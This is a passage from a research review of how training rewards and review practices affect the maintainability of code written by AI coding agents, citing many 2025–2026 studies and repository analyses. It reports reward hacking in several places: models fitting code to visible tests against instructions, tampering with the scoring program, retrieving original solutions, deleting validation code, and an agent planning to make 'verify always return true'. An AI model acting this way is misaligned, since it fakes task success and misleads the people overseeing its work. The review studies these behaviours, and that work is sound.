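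Telling an agent that a maintainer will judge its code may also have little effect when the agent can see tests, because it may still write whatever makes them pass. In *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), models frequently fitted their code to visible tests even after the researchers had told them not to use those tests.

An agent also faces no penalty for ignoring a reminder. On SlopCodeBench, agents that received only the reminder went back to between 38% and 60% of the functions that were over the limit. A maintainer, by contrast, can refuse to merge the work. The agent may write more carefully to avoid a refusal, or it may fix the code after receiving one. Only more careful writing would support the claim, and it can be measured only in first drafts.

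Adding two groups to the experiment that announces either a maintainer or a test score could separate these possibilities. One group would be asked for maintainable code with no mention of a reviewer. If its code were as good as the code written for a maintainer, mentioning the reviewer would have added nothing to a plain request. The other group would be told that a maintainer will read the code and comment but can't reject it. Comparing this group with the maintainer group would show whether the power to reject matters. Every group should receive its announcement equally often, because a message after every change may work better than a single sentence at the start.

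The researchers should also check that agents understood the announcement, since an agent that ignored it would produce the same code in every group. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) varied whether a user or a private grader would see a model's answer, then checked the model's understanding by asking who would receive the answer and whether correctness or the user's approval would determine the score. In a coding experiment, the researchers should ask these questions after saving the first draft, because asking earlier would remind the agent of the reviewer while it was still writing.

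## Training on test results, speed or quality scores

Training that rewards agents for passing tests ignores code structure, but that alone doesn't make the structure worse. People often blame agents' messy code on this kind of training.

### A reward that ignores structure

Suppose a model attempts the parcel-pricing task four times during training. Two attempts look up the prices in a table, like version A, and two repeat the surcharge five times, like version B. GRPO, a common training method, compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Roughly, it makes attempts above the average more likely and attempts below it less likely.

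| Attempt | Design | Tests | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Table | Pass | 1 | +0.25 |
| 2 | Table, with a typing error | Fail | 0 | −0.75 |
| 3 | Five copies | Pass | 1 | +0.25 |
| 4 | Five copies | Pass | 1 | +0.25 |

Training encourages attempts 1 and 3 equally, although a maintainer would prefer attempt 1. The typing error happens to count against tables in this group, but such accidents should cancel out over many groups if both designs pass equally often.

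Training changes the code's structure when one design passes the tests more often than another. If tables pass 90% of the time and copies 80%, and the model writes each half the time, the average reward is 0.85. Tables then score 0.05 above average and copies 0.05 below, so training makes tables more common even though nobody rewarded tidiness. If copies pass more often, training makes copies more common instead. Rewarding another property, such as length, can also change the structure, because version B is longer than version A.

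A researcher therefore can't predict from a pass-or-fail reward alone whether training will improve or worsen code quality. They can estimate the likely direction before training by having the model attempt each task many times and comparing the pass rates of its tidier and messier attempts.

### Rewarding tests, quality checks or both

An early controlled comparison comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), under three rewards:

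- The test reward was the share of unit tests that the program passed.
- The quality reward was 1 if an automatic checker found no problems and 0 otherwise.
- The combined reward, which they call REAL, was the average of the other two.

Yao and colleagues used MyPy to check maintainability. MyPy examines Python code without running it and reports missing type annotations (labels for the kind of data a function takes and returns) and operations on the wrong kind of data. The table gives results on 519 programming problems kept out of training. The last column, calculated from the published rates, is the share of working programs that also passed MyPy.

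| Size | Reward | Works | Passes MyPy | Both | Working programs that pass MyPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Before training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% | 25% |
| 0.5B | Tests | 25.0% | 17.3% | 7.5% | 30% |
| 0.5B | Quality | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% | 100% |
| 0.5B | Combined | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% | 95% |
| 3B | Before training | 49.9% | 14.1% | 9.8% | 20% |
| 3B | Tests | 56.1% | 14.6% | 11.4% | 20% |
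| 3B | Quality | 46.6% | 93.8% | 44.3% | 95% |
| 3B | Combined | 55.5% | 92.7% | 52.4% | 94% |
| 7B | Before training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% | 18% |
| 7B | Tests | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% | 18% |
| 7B | Quality | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% | 96% |
| 7B | Combined | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% | 93% |

Training on tests alone made the two larger models better at solving problems but did not change how likely their working programs were to pass MyPy. The parcel example predicts this for a quality unrelated to passing the tests. Type annotations normally have no effect when a Python program runs, so leaving them out does not change the test score.

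Security changed far more. On a separate set of tasks, the models had to write database queries that resist SQL injection, an attack in which somebody types a database command into a form and the program runs it. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 55 of 85 test tasks, and 50 of those 55 programs passed the security check. After training on tests alone, it solved 74, but only 3 of those 74 passed. The share of all programs that were secure also fell for the smaller models, from 54% to 5% for the smallest and from 46% to 8% for the next smallest.

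Yao and colleagues don't explain why security fell when type checks held steady. Perhaps the models passed the tests more often when they inserted the user's input directly into the query than when they used the safer method, so the reward reinforced the unsafe method. Training on tests can badly damage some qualities that the tests don't measure and leave others unchanged.

The combined reward performed best. With it, 62.0% of the largest model's programs both worked and passed MyPy, compared with 12.1% after training on tests alone. The model solved just as many problems either way. Asking the untrained model for maintainable code raised its MyPy pass rate only from 15.8% to 23.1%.

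However, MyPy covers only a small part of maintainability. It would report an error in an annotated version B because the function returns nothing for an unknown type of parcel. If the model added a last line that raised an exception, version B would pass even with all five copies of the surcharge still in it. Yao and colleagues' comparison therefore doesn't show how test rewards affect duplication, complexity or design. Its largest model is also tiny by current standards, and each answer was a single short program.

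### Does a better score mean better code?

Rewarding quality alone can cause a different kind of failure. In early experiments, Yao and colleagues found that a model trained this way learned to write empty programs or only comments, which left nothing for the checker to flag. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that other work also found a tendency towards empty, trivial or very short code, and that the reinforcement-learning methods that avoid it also reward correctness. This collapse is not inevitable, though. In the table, the quality reward ruined the smallest model's ability to solve problems but lowered the largest model's score by only 2.5 percentage points.

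*Beyond Passing Tests* points out, about REAL, that scoring a model with the same checker that trained it can also exaggerate the improvement. The paper's own experiment, from October 2026, includes more independent measures. It trained two Gemma 4 models with a reward that required a program to pass its tests and have no problems flagged by automatic code checkers. It then compared them with the untrained models, giving every model four attempts and using the same selection program to choose the best.

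This method and two other kinds of training on checked code reduced maintainability warnings in the models' code by 2.5 to 6.7 per thousand lines. The reward had no clear effect on complexity, and two human raters scored the resulting code only 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.26. The models had learned to avoid what the checkers count, but there was little sign that a person would find the code easier to maintain.

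Training had an inconsistent effect on correctness. On an older set of problems, the larger Gemma model's solve rate after training was 7.7 percentage points below its single-attempt rate before training, while the smaller model's rate did not clearly change. Neither model's rate clearly changed on newer contest problems, which makes a general loss of ability less likely.

Most researchers who train models on code don't measure side effects on other qualities. Of the 124 training studies in the review, 114 measured correctness, but only 15 measured a quality other than the one the training was meant to improve. When a study reports faster or safer code, readers usually can't tell whether the code also became harder to read.

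In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared five rewards on four models. One reward came from a checker that doesn't run the code. It was often a good substitute for running tests, and it cut training time by up to half for some models. But they used it to make training for correctness more efficient, and they measured only whether a model's first answer passed, which they acknowledge doesn't capture readability or maintainability.

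Training with a reward for similarity to a reference solution did have one visible, unintended effect. Two of the models tended to write shorter answers, because the reference solutions were concise. A researcher who measured only verbosity might have concluded that the models had learned to write more carefully.

### When tests reward the wrong behaviour

The parcel example assumes that the tests correctly identify working code, but training tests are often less reliable. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes problems with tasks the team built automatically from GitHub pull requests. Some instructions were only a few words long or referred to private discussions. Some tests checked behaviour unrelated to the instructions, and others required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake. A good solution can fail such tests, and training then discourages it.

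The team built an agent to find and remove unsuitable tasks. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two benchmarks of real issues and made little difference on a third. Even in the agent's best configuration for judging whether tests matched the instructions, human reviewers found mismatches in about a quarter of the tasks it approved.

Even sound tests can reward a model for reaching the answer in an unacceptable way. The Qwen team reviewed its model's steps during training tasks and recorded how often each suspicious behaviour occurred and how often attempts with that behaviour passed. Overall, 60.0% of attempts passed.

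| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history for clues | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the scoring program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the original solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Attempts that retrieved the solution were rare but passed most often, so a pass-or-fail reward would tend to encourage retrieval. Attempts that fitted code to the visible tests, the behaviour most likely to leave awkward special cases, passed less often. This doesn't prove that training discourages such fitting, since the model may have done it mainly on tasks that were hard for it. Comparing attempts at the same task would show whether the difficulty of the tasks explains the lower pass rate.

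The team then trained one version with a monitor that reduced the reward for suspicious shortcuts and another without it. On average across three benchmarks, the version without the monitor solved 40.2% of tasks without a detected shortcut and another 28.6% with one. With the monitor, the figures were 60.5% and 0.6%. Late in the unmonitored training, legitimate solutions declined sharply, even though the test score could still look good.

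The monitor checked for illegitimate shortcuts rather than untidy code, so a messy but legitimate fix would still have counted as a success. But shortcuts can also damage the code itself. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (2025), longer training raised an agent's success rate to 65%, but the agent did so by removing validation code. A maintainer would object to losing those checks even if the rest of the change were tidy.

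*Beyond Passing Tests* cites an agent that, during a leading developer's training run, planned to "circumvent the tests by making verify always return true". It notes that a program written around special cases can count as correct and still be unmaintainable, but it found no study that measured how exploiting tests in training affects code quality.

### Two proposed causes

Some people online suggest that coding models write messy code because they never have to maintain it in training. The training described in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. The model's software-engineering tasks came from real pull requests and from bugs that the developers added to existing projects. The reward depended on completing the task, with penalties for taking too many turns and for badly formatted tool calls. The report describes no reward for code structure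 and no stage at which the model has to extend its own earlier fix.

To test this explanation, a researcher could train two copies of a model on the same sequences of related tasks, rewarding both only for test results. One copy would start every task from the developers' code, while the other would continue from its own. If having to maintain its own code leads a model to write better code, the second copy should write more maintainable programs on new tasks, including when it is told that nobody will extend them.

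The lesson might be weaker than the explanation suggests. The drop of about 5 points in the CodeThread comparison would lower a pass-or-fail reward by only about 0.05 per follow-up task on average. SWE-Maintain traced most of the difficulty to faulty behaviour, and agents with much lower erosion did no better at later SlopCodeBench stages. A model trained on its own code might therefore learn to leave fewer bugs without writing much tidier code. It might also learn a coding style that suits agents but not people.

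The other proposed cause is that graders judge hard-to-check work by its appearance. This fits Greenblatt's suspicion that training rewarded habits that make work look successful. For example, a grader that can't tell whether a web page works may reward one that only looks complete. The Qwen team tested a similar idea by training a model to build web pages under three kinds of automatic judge. Two judged static evidence, such as screenshots. The third planned a series of clicks and other actions, ran them in a browser, and judged the results.

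Under the static judges, the model learned to raise its score by writing more and more styling and script code. Its output stayed stable in length under the interactive judge, and its test scores were higher. This is good evidence that how a judge inspects work can change how much code a model writes. The team didn't measure whether the longer code was harder to maintain, but such padding usually gives the next programmer more to read.

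A language model judge that rewards readability could bring its bias towards length into training. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites chatbot research in which a reward for length alone reproduced most of the benefit of training on human preferences. It also cites a bias in GRPO itself that makes answers longer, especially wrong ones. The paper found no study of code that controlled for length in a judge's reward. Researchers can do this by comparing programs of similar length, or by checking whether the judge's score rises when they add useless lines.

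Users can complain about things that tests miss, so their reactions could also serve as a reward. The Qwen team extracted reactions from more than 125,000 sessions between its company's engineers and a coding assistant. Of the replies after the initial request, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% positive. Failures to carry out the task accounted for 56.6% of the negative reactions, and misunderstandings for another 21.1%. At most about 22% could have been about maintainability, and users who don't read the code can't complain about its structure. A model trained on these reactions would therefore learn mainly to do what the user asked.

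### Training for speed

Training for "performance" can also mean rewarding fast programs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did this with Python solutions to programming-contest problems. In one of its best versions, a program earned the full reward only if it passed every correctness test and ranked among the fastest 30% against human solutions.

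| Model | Reward | Correct | Correct and in the fastest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Tests | 43.5% | 18.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Tests and speed | 46.2% | 31.3% |
| CWM 32B | Tests | 69.8% | 30.7% |
| CWM 32B | Tests and speed | 70.2% | 50.4% |

The programs became much faster without becoming less reliable on these problems. The main results don't include measures of readability, complexity or duplication, so they can't show whether the speedup made the code harder to maintain.

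The researchers asked a language model to classify why the speed-trained CWM model's programs beat those of the model trained on tests alone. In 47% of the comparisons it could classify, the main reason was better handling of input and output. In another 34%, the reason was a small saving such as stopping a loop early. Better algorithms, data structures and mathematical shortcuts together accounted for about 15%. Small savings can make code harder to follow, but some make it simpler, so somebody would have to read the programs to find out which effect they had here.

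The one direct sign of a structural change is that the speed-trained models tended to remove class wrappers, method calls and unused parts of an interface. This may be good tidying in a one-file contest program, but in a larger project other code may depend on the interface, or a maintainer may want it for the next feature. Chambon and colleagues attribute the removals to rewarding speed on problems that accept stripped-down programs, and to leaving instruction-following examples out of some models' earlier training. They suggest adding constraints that preserve interfaces.

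In their results from training on tests alone, speed was another quality that went unrewarded. Qwen 2.5 32B learned to solve more problems but not to solve them faster. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, its share of correct solutions rose from 49.2% to 54.8%, while the share that were both correct and in the fastest half went from 22.2% to 21.1%, a change small enough to be chance.

The experiments also show that the way a reward combines two aims matters. Under REAL's simple average, a tidy program that runs but fails every test earns 0.5, the same as a messy program that passes them all. When Chambon and colleagues added speed to correctness in a similar way, the 7-billion-parameter model solved between 35.8% and 42.2% of problems, compared with between 45.6% and 47.6% when speed counted only for correct programs. The loss was much smaller for the larger CWM model, and REAL's average did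 little harm to correctness in Yao and colleagues' tests. Still, giving credit for quality only after a program works is safer, and it removes any incentive to write tidy code that does not work.

### No before-and-after measurement for frontier models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published measurements of code structure before and after training a frontier model only on test results. The claim that such training made today's agents write messy code is therefore a hypothesis. The closest evidence is Yao and colleagues' comparison, but it used small models and mainly checked types.

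In *Beyond Passing Tests*, the models that solved more problems also wrote cleaner code. Across thirteen models, the correlation between success on new contest problems and maintainability warnings per thousand lines was −0.96. On larger tasks, the correlation between success and erosion was −0.97. This is evidence against the idea that models write messier code as they get better at passing tests, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of training on test results because the models also differ in size, data and training methods.

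Even comparing one model before and after its full training would not isolate the effect of the test reward. Qwen3-Coder-Next also learned from code reviews, from answers ranked by a judging model, and from specialist models for tasks such as web development. Any of these could have improved or worsened its code.

Researchers could run the missing experiment on an open model:

1. Save a copy of the model before reinforcement learning begins.
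2. Train one version on test results alone, and another on the same tasks with a quality score that counts only when the tests pass.
3. Save each version at regular intervals.
4. Give every saved version the same new tasks and a prompt that mentions neither quality nor a judge.
5. Compare structure only on tasks that both the original model and the trained version solve.
6. Have maintainers review a sample without knowing which version wrote it.
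7. Repeat the training several times, because two runs with the same reward can differ.

The main measure of structure should be independent of the quality score used in training, and researchers should report code length alongside it.

Training small models takes a manageable amount of computing power. Ouyang and colleagues completed more than 20 training runs on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters using a single high-end GPU. Training on longer tasks would take more, but those tasks matter most, because a short program gives a model few chances to duplicate logic or put too much of it in one function. Chambon and colleagues used eight GPU servers for about a day for one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, and their runs with 32 billion parameters needed 32 servers for a day and a half.

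If structure worsens in the version trained on tests but not in the other, the test reward is a likely cause, and adding a quality score is a plausible remedy. If it worsens in both, the cause may be something they share, such as the tasks or a training method that favours long answers. If it changes in neither, the poor structure probably comes from an earlier stage, such as the code the model first learned from. This last problem may grow in future models, as code written by agents makes up a growing share of their training data.

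## Studying agent-written code in real repositories

Agents have already written a large amount of code in public and company repositories, and researchers can study it without running an agent. Unlike benchmarks, real repositories contain changes that somebody needed and months of later edits. But, as with first-hand reports, people don't assign the work at random, so two groups of changes can differ for many reasons besides who wrote them.

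### Finding the agents' code

Researchers first have to work out which code an agent wrote. In public repositories, they usually look for traces the tools leave. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, searched for different traces depending on the tool. OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot create branches whose names start with `codex/` or `copilot/`. Devin and Google's Jules open pull requests from their own bot accounts. Claude Code adds a credit such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude", but users can turn this off.

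Searches like these can miss most of the agents' work. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, examined about 349,000 pull requests that changed infrastructure code, the files that configure servers, networks and other cloud resources. The account or description identified an agent in 10,779 of them. When the researchers also searched every commit, they found about 27,800 more. Without that second search, they would have counted most of these as human work, and the human and agent groups would have looked more alike than they were.

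Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, identified AI-written code from programmers' comments, such as a note that ChatGPT wrote the function below. They compared each piece with code of similar length written in the same repository before its first known use of AI. The structural differences were small. Duplication across files was lower in the AI-written code (13.2%, compared with 26.6%), the opposite of what SlopCodeBench found for agents. But in most of the comments, programmers credited chatbots like ChatGPT, so a person had usually chosen the code, pasted it in and perhaps edited it, which makes the result weak evidence about agents that work alone.

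### How merging selects the code

Most studies of real repositories look at merged code, which reviewers have already filtered. Suppose an agent opens 100 pull requests that all work, but 40 of them are messy. Reviewers merge 54 of the 60 clean ones and 10 of the 40 messy ones. Then 10 of the 64 merged pull requests (16%) are messy, compared with 40% of those the agent opened. Reviewers also ask for corrections before they merge, so even the messy merged code may be tidier than the agent's first drafts.

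The strength of this selection varies between agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 37,623 pull requests opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in fairly popular public repositories. The table shows the share that maintainers merged and the share of merged changes that were reverted (undone) within 90 days.

| Who opened the pull request | Number | Merged | Reverted after merging |
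|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 12.5% |
| People | 4,027 | 76% | 11.5% |

A comparison of merged code from Codex and Copilot includes 83% of Codex's work but only 43% of Copilot's, so the Copilot sample is much more selected. A low merge rate also doesn't prove that an agent writes bad code. A maintainer may reject a change because it duplicates another or because the project no longer needs it.

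Merging doesn't always mean that a maintainer reviewed the code, either. In Popescu and colleagues' sample, half of the merged Codex pull requests were accepted within about 30 seconds. Perhaps nobody read them, or the user had read the code in Codex before opening the pull request. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among agent-written pull requests with a recorded review, AI agents were the only reviewers for 57.6% and people were the only reviewers for 8.1%.

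### Problems that remained in merged bug fixes

In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) looked for problems in 1,210 agent-written bug fixes merged into Python projects. They ran SonarQube on the project just before and after each fix and counted the new warnings.

Their counts add up to 1,190 new warnings. About 89% were for "code smells", patterns in working code that may make it harder to maintain. The most common were repeated pieces of text (212), functions that were too hard to follow (157) and unused function inputs (114). Only 48 warnings were for likely bugs, but SonarQube put 41 of those in its most severe category. The most common bug was calling a function with the wrong number of inputs, which normally crashes a Python program when it reaches that line.

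Of the 1,210 merged agent fixes that Cynthia and colleagues studied, 1,020 (84%) added no warnings, although they conclude that agents' fixes frequently introduce problems. A few fixes added many warnings, including one by Cursor that added 233, almost a fifth of all the warnings added.

The researchers adjusted for the size of the change by dividing the number of warnings by the number of changed lines. After this adjustment, the differences between agents were no longer statistically significant, though Cursor's median rate was still higher. But the adjusted comparison seems to leave out fixes with no warnings. More than three-quarters of Cursor's fixes had none, so its median rate would have been zero if they had been included. The comparison therefore covers how many warnings flawed fixes contain for their size, not how often each agent produces a flawed fix.

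The study also had no human comparison group. People's bug fixes add warnings too, and without knowing how often, we can't tell whether 16% of fixes adding new warnings is high or low.

Of the 1,802 fixes that agents submitted to the projects, 592 were never merged. Running SonarQube on those as well would show whether maintainers tended to reject the messier ones.

### AI-written C++ at a large company

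Companies can avoid most of the guesswork about authorship by keeping records as code is written. In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, had such records for 3.52 million changes at a large technology company they do not name. The company's tools logged whether a person or an AI tool had produced each part of a change. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the AI tools' share rose from 29% to 69%. That share includes short completions as well as agents' work, so the results don't describe agents alone.

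The table compares AI-written C++ with human-written C++. A ratio of 2 means twice as many.

| Measure | AI compared with human |
|---|---|
| Changes reverted after merging | about 0.9 |
| Failed builds | about 1.3 |
| Blocking review threads | 1.92 |
| All review comments | 1.39 |
| Loops | about 2 |
| Uses of the standard library | about 0.4 |
| Maintainability and readability warnings | 1.08 |

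A blocking thread is a reviewer's objection that the author has to resolve before merging. The figure for library use is uncertain because the paper's text gives a reduction of 30% to 40%, but the ratio of 0.4 in its table implies 60%.

The results for loops and library calls are probably related. Here are two ways to check whether a list of orders contains a particular number.

```cpp
// Library call
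bool found = std::find(orders.begin(), orders.end(), id) != orders.end();

// Loop
bool found = false;
for (int order : orders) {
    if (order == id) {
        found = true;
        break;
    }
}
```

Both versions work, but a programmer who knows the library can see at once that the first is a search, and has to read the whole loop to be sure that the second is too. One such loop hardly matters, but the problem is more serious when the company has its own well-tested function for a complicated job and the AI tool writes another one.

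The ratio of 1.92 does not adjust for the size of the changes. The median AI-written change affected 89 lines, compared with 33 for human-written ones, so although reviewers raised more objections per AI-written change, they may well have raised fewer per line. LeadDev's *AI code is correct and still costs you more* (2026) presents the ratio as evidence that reviewers had to work harder, but does not mention the difference in size.

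### What the company's reviewers caught

AI-written changes failed to build more often before merging, but people reverted them slightly less often afterwards. That is what we would expect if automatic checks and reviewers were catching most of the broken code. But the extra loops were still there in reviewed code. Tran and colleagues found no clear link between the length of a review, or its number of rounds, and whether inefficient code survived.

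Review at this company seems to have filtered out broken code better than inefficient code. This makes sense, because a reviewer can easily object to code that breaks the build, but to object to a correct loop, the reviewer has to know that a suitable library function exists and think the change is worth another round of review.

A low reversion rate suggests that the AI-written code worked, but it doesn't show that the code was maintainable, since people rarely revert a change just for being messy. The rate may also be low because AI-written changes contained more new code, and people may have less reason to undo a new feature that nothing else depends on.

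The warnings are more direct evidence, and the problem they show is fairly mild. AI-written code had 8% more maintainability and readability warnings, but most of the excess came from checks on how C++ files refer to one another. It had fewer warnings about unclear code, poor names and tangled control flow, and the median function was equally complex in both groups. The AI-written code was not generally messy by the time the company accepted it. Tran and colleagues do not give the same breakdown for first drafts, so their study cannot show how much of the tidying happened in review.

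### Projects before and after they adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared whole projects rather than individual changes. The researchers found 806 public repositories with configuration files for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They treated the date these files first appeared in a project as the date it adopted Cursor.

Projects that adopt a new tool may already be growing faster than others. To account for this, the researchers used each project's age and its recent and earlier activity to estimate how likely it was to adopt Cursor. They then matched each adopter with up to three non-adopters that had a similar likelihood and the same main programming language. This produced a comparison group of 1,380 repositories.

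The researchers used difference-in-differences. If complexity grew by 50% in the adopting projects and by 10% in the others over the same months, they would attribute only the extra growth to Cursor. This works if the two groups would have followed similar paths without Cursor. The researchers found no clear sign that the groups had been diverging before adoption.

| Outcome | Average change after adoption | Statistically significant? |
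|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | No |
| Lines added | +28.6% | Yes |
| SonarQube warnings | +30.3% | Yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | No |
| Complexity of the whole code base | +41.6% | Yes |

In the first month, projects added roughly three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have. This gain had disappeared after two months, but the increases in warnings and complexity lasted.

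Much of the increase probably came from writing more code. A second analysis, which accounted for changes in each project's size and output, found that adopting Cursor raised complexity by about 9% and had no clear effect on warnings. That still suggests the code became somewhat more complex for its size. The analysis also found that growing complexity slowed later work, but not by enough to explain why the early gain vanished. The researchers suspect that some developers became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it.

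The study does not record who used Cursor on a given day or which changes anyone reviewed. The median project had three contributors and 18 pull requests in its whole history, so much of the new code was probably merged without review. Complexity might have risen less in projects with strict maintainers, but the researchers did not compare projects on that basis. All the projects adopted Cursor before April 2025, when agents were much weaker.

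### When reviews become more lenient everywhere

Studies of how agents affect developers need a comparison group, because developers' behavior may have been changing anyway. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) studied 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their repositories. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but this change alone does not show that working with agents made them careless.

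But Awan also followed 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity, and their reviews changed in much the same way, so the agents were probably not the cause.

Two other changes did seem to be linked to agents. Descriptions of pull requests became 76.8% longer, and developers' testing habits improved a little.

However, some developers in the control group may have used agents without saying so. Awan used a public collection of agent-written pull requests that, according to Barrak and colleagues, mainly captures work openly credited to an agent. If control developers did use agents, Awan could have mistaken an effect of AI for a general trend.

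The choice of comparison can reverse a result. In Barrak and colleagues' data, maintainers merged 87.4% of the pull requests in which only the commits revealed an agent, and 78.9% of human ones. Within the same repository, though, they merged these agent pull requests 4.0 percentage points less often than human ones. The result probably reverses because people use agents more in repositories that merge nearly everything.

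### Strict and light review side by side

The most useful test of the claim about reviewers would compare similar agent-written changes under strict and light review. None of these studies does that, but a few come close enough to show what it would involve.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output of merged pull requests. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's "created by AI" label, and each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

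Lighter human review did not lead to an obvious rise in failures. Reversions stayed at about the same share of pull requests or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix soon after merging an AI-written change than to open a new feature. But newer models arrived during the same months, the mix of work changed, and automated reviewers may have caught some of what people missed. The researchers did not measure complexity or duplication, and they say their measures miss maintainability, so the code could have become harder to change without affecting these figures.

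Comparing agents by how much review they received is even more misleading. Copilot's pull requests got the most human reviews in Kraishan's data, an average of 3.6 each, while Codex's typically got one or two quick ones. Yet maintainers reverted merged Copilot changes about twice as often. Review surely did not cause the extra reversions. People may have given Copilot harder tasks, or used it in projects where maintainers watch more closely for faults. The review records also covered 51% of Copilot's pull requests but only 5% of Codex's.

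Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, compared review by people alone with review by bots alone. Pull request authors abandoned more of the changes that only bots had reviewed. But the study measured whether changes were merged, so it doesn't show which kind of review produced better code.

A stronger study could use a change in the rules. Late in He, Agarwal and colleagues' study, the company began letting some pull requests through with AI review and automatic approval. If a company introduced such a rule in some repositories before others, researchers could compare the two groups over the same months:

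1. Include only changes by the same agent and model, and match them by size and type of task.
2. Save the first version of each pull request as well as the merged one.
3. Record what the agent's instructions said about review, and whether they changed with the rule.
4. Measure structure and later bug fixes in both groups, and include pull requests that nobody merged.
5. Have maintainers from outside the company rate a sample without knowing which rule applied.

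If the first versions stay the same but the merged ones get worse, strict review had been filtering out worse code. If the first versions get worse too, the agent may have been writing more carefully for strict reviewers. That result would be closer to the original claim but would not prove it, because developers who expect easy approval may write vaguer prompts or stop correcting the agent before they open the pull request.

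An agent can adapt its code to strict reviewers only if it has information about them, such as from the prompt or the project's guidelines. Most repositories don't keep the prompts, so their histories can show a good deal about what reviewers remove but much less about whether the agent wrote differently because it expected review.
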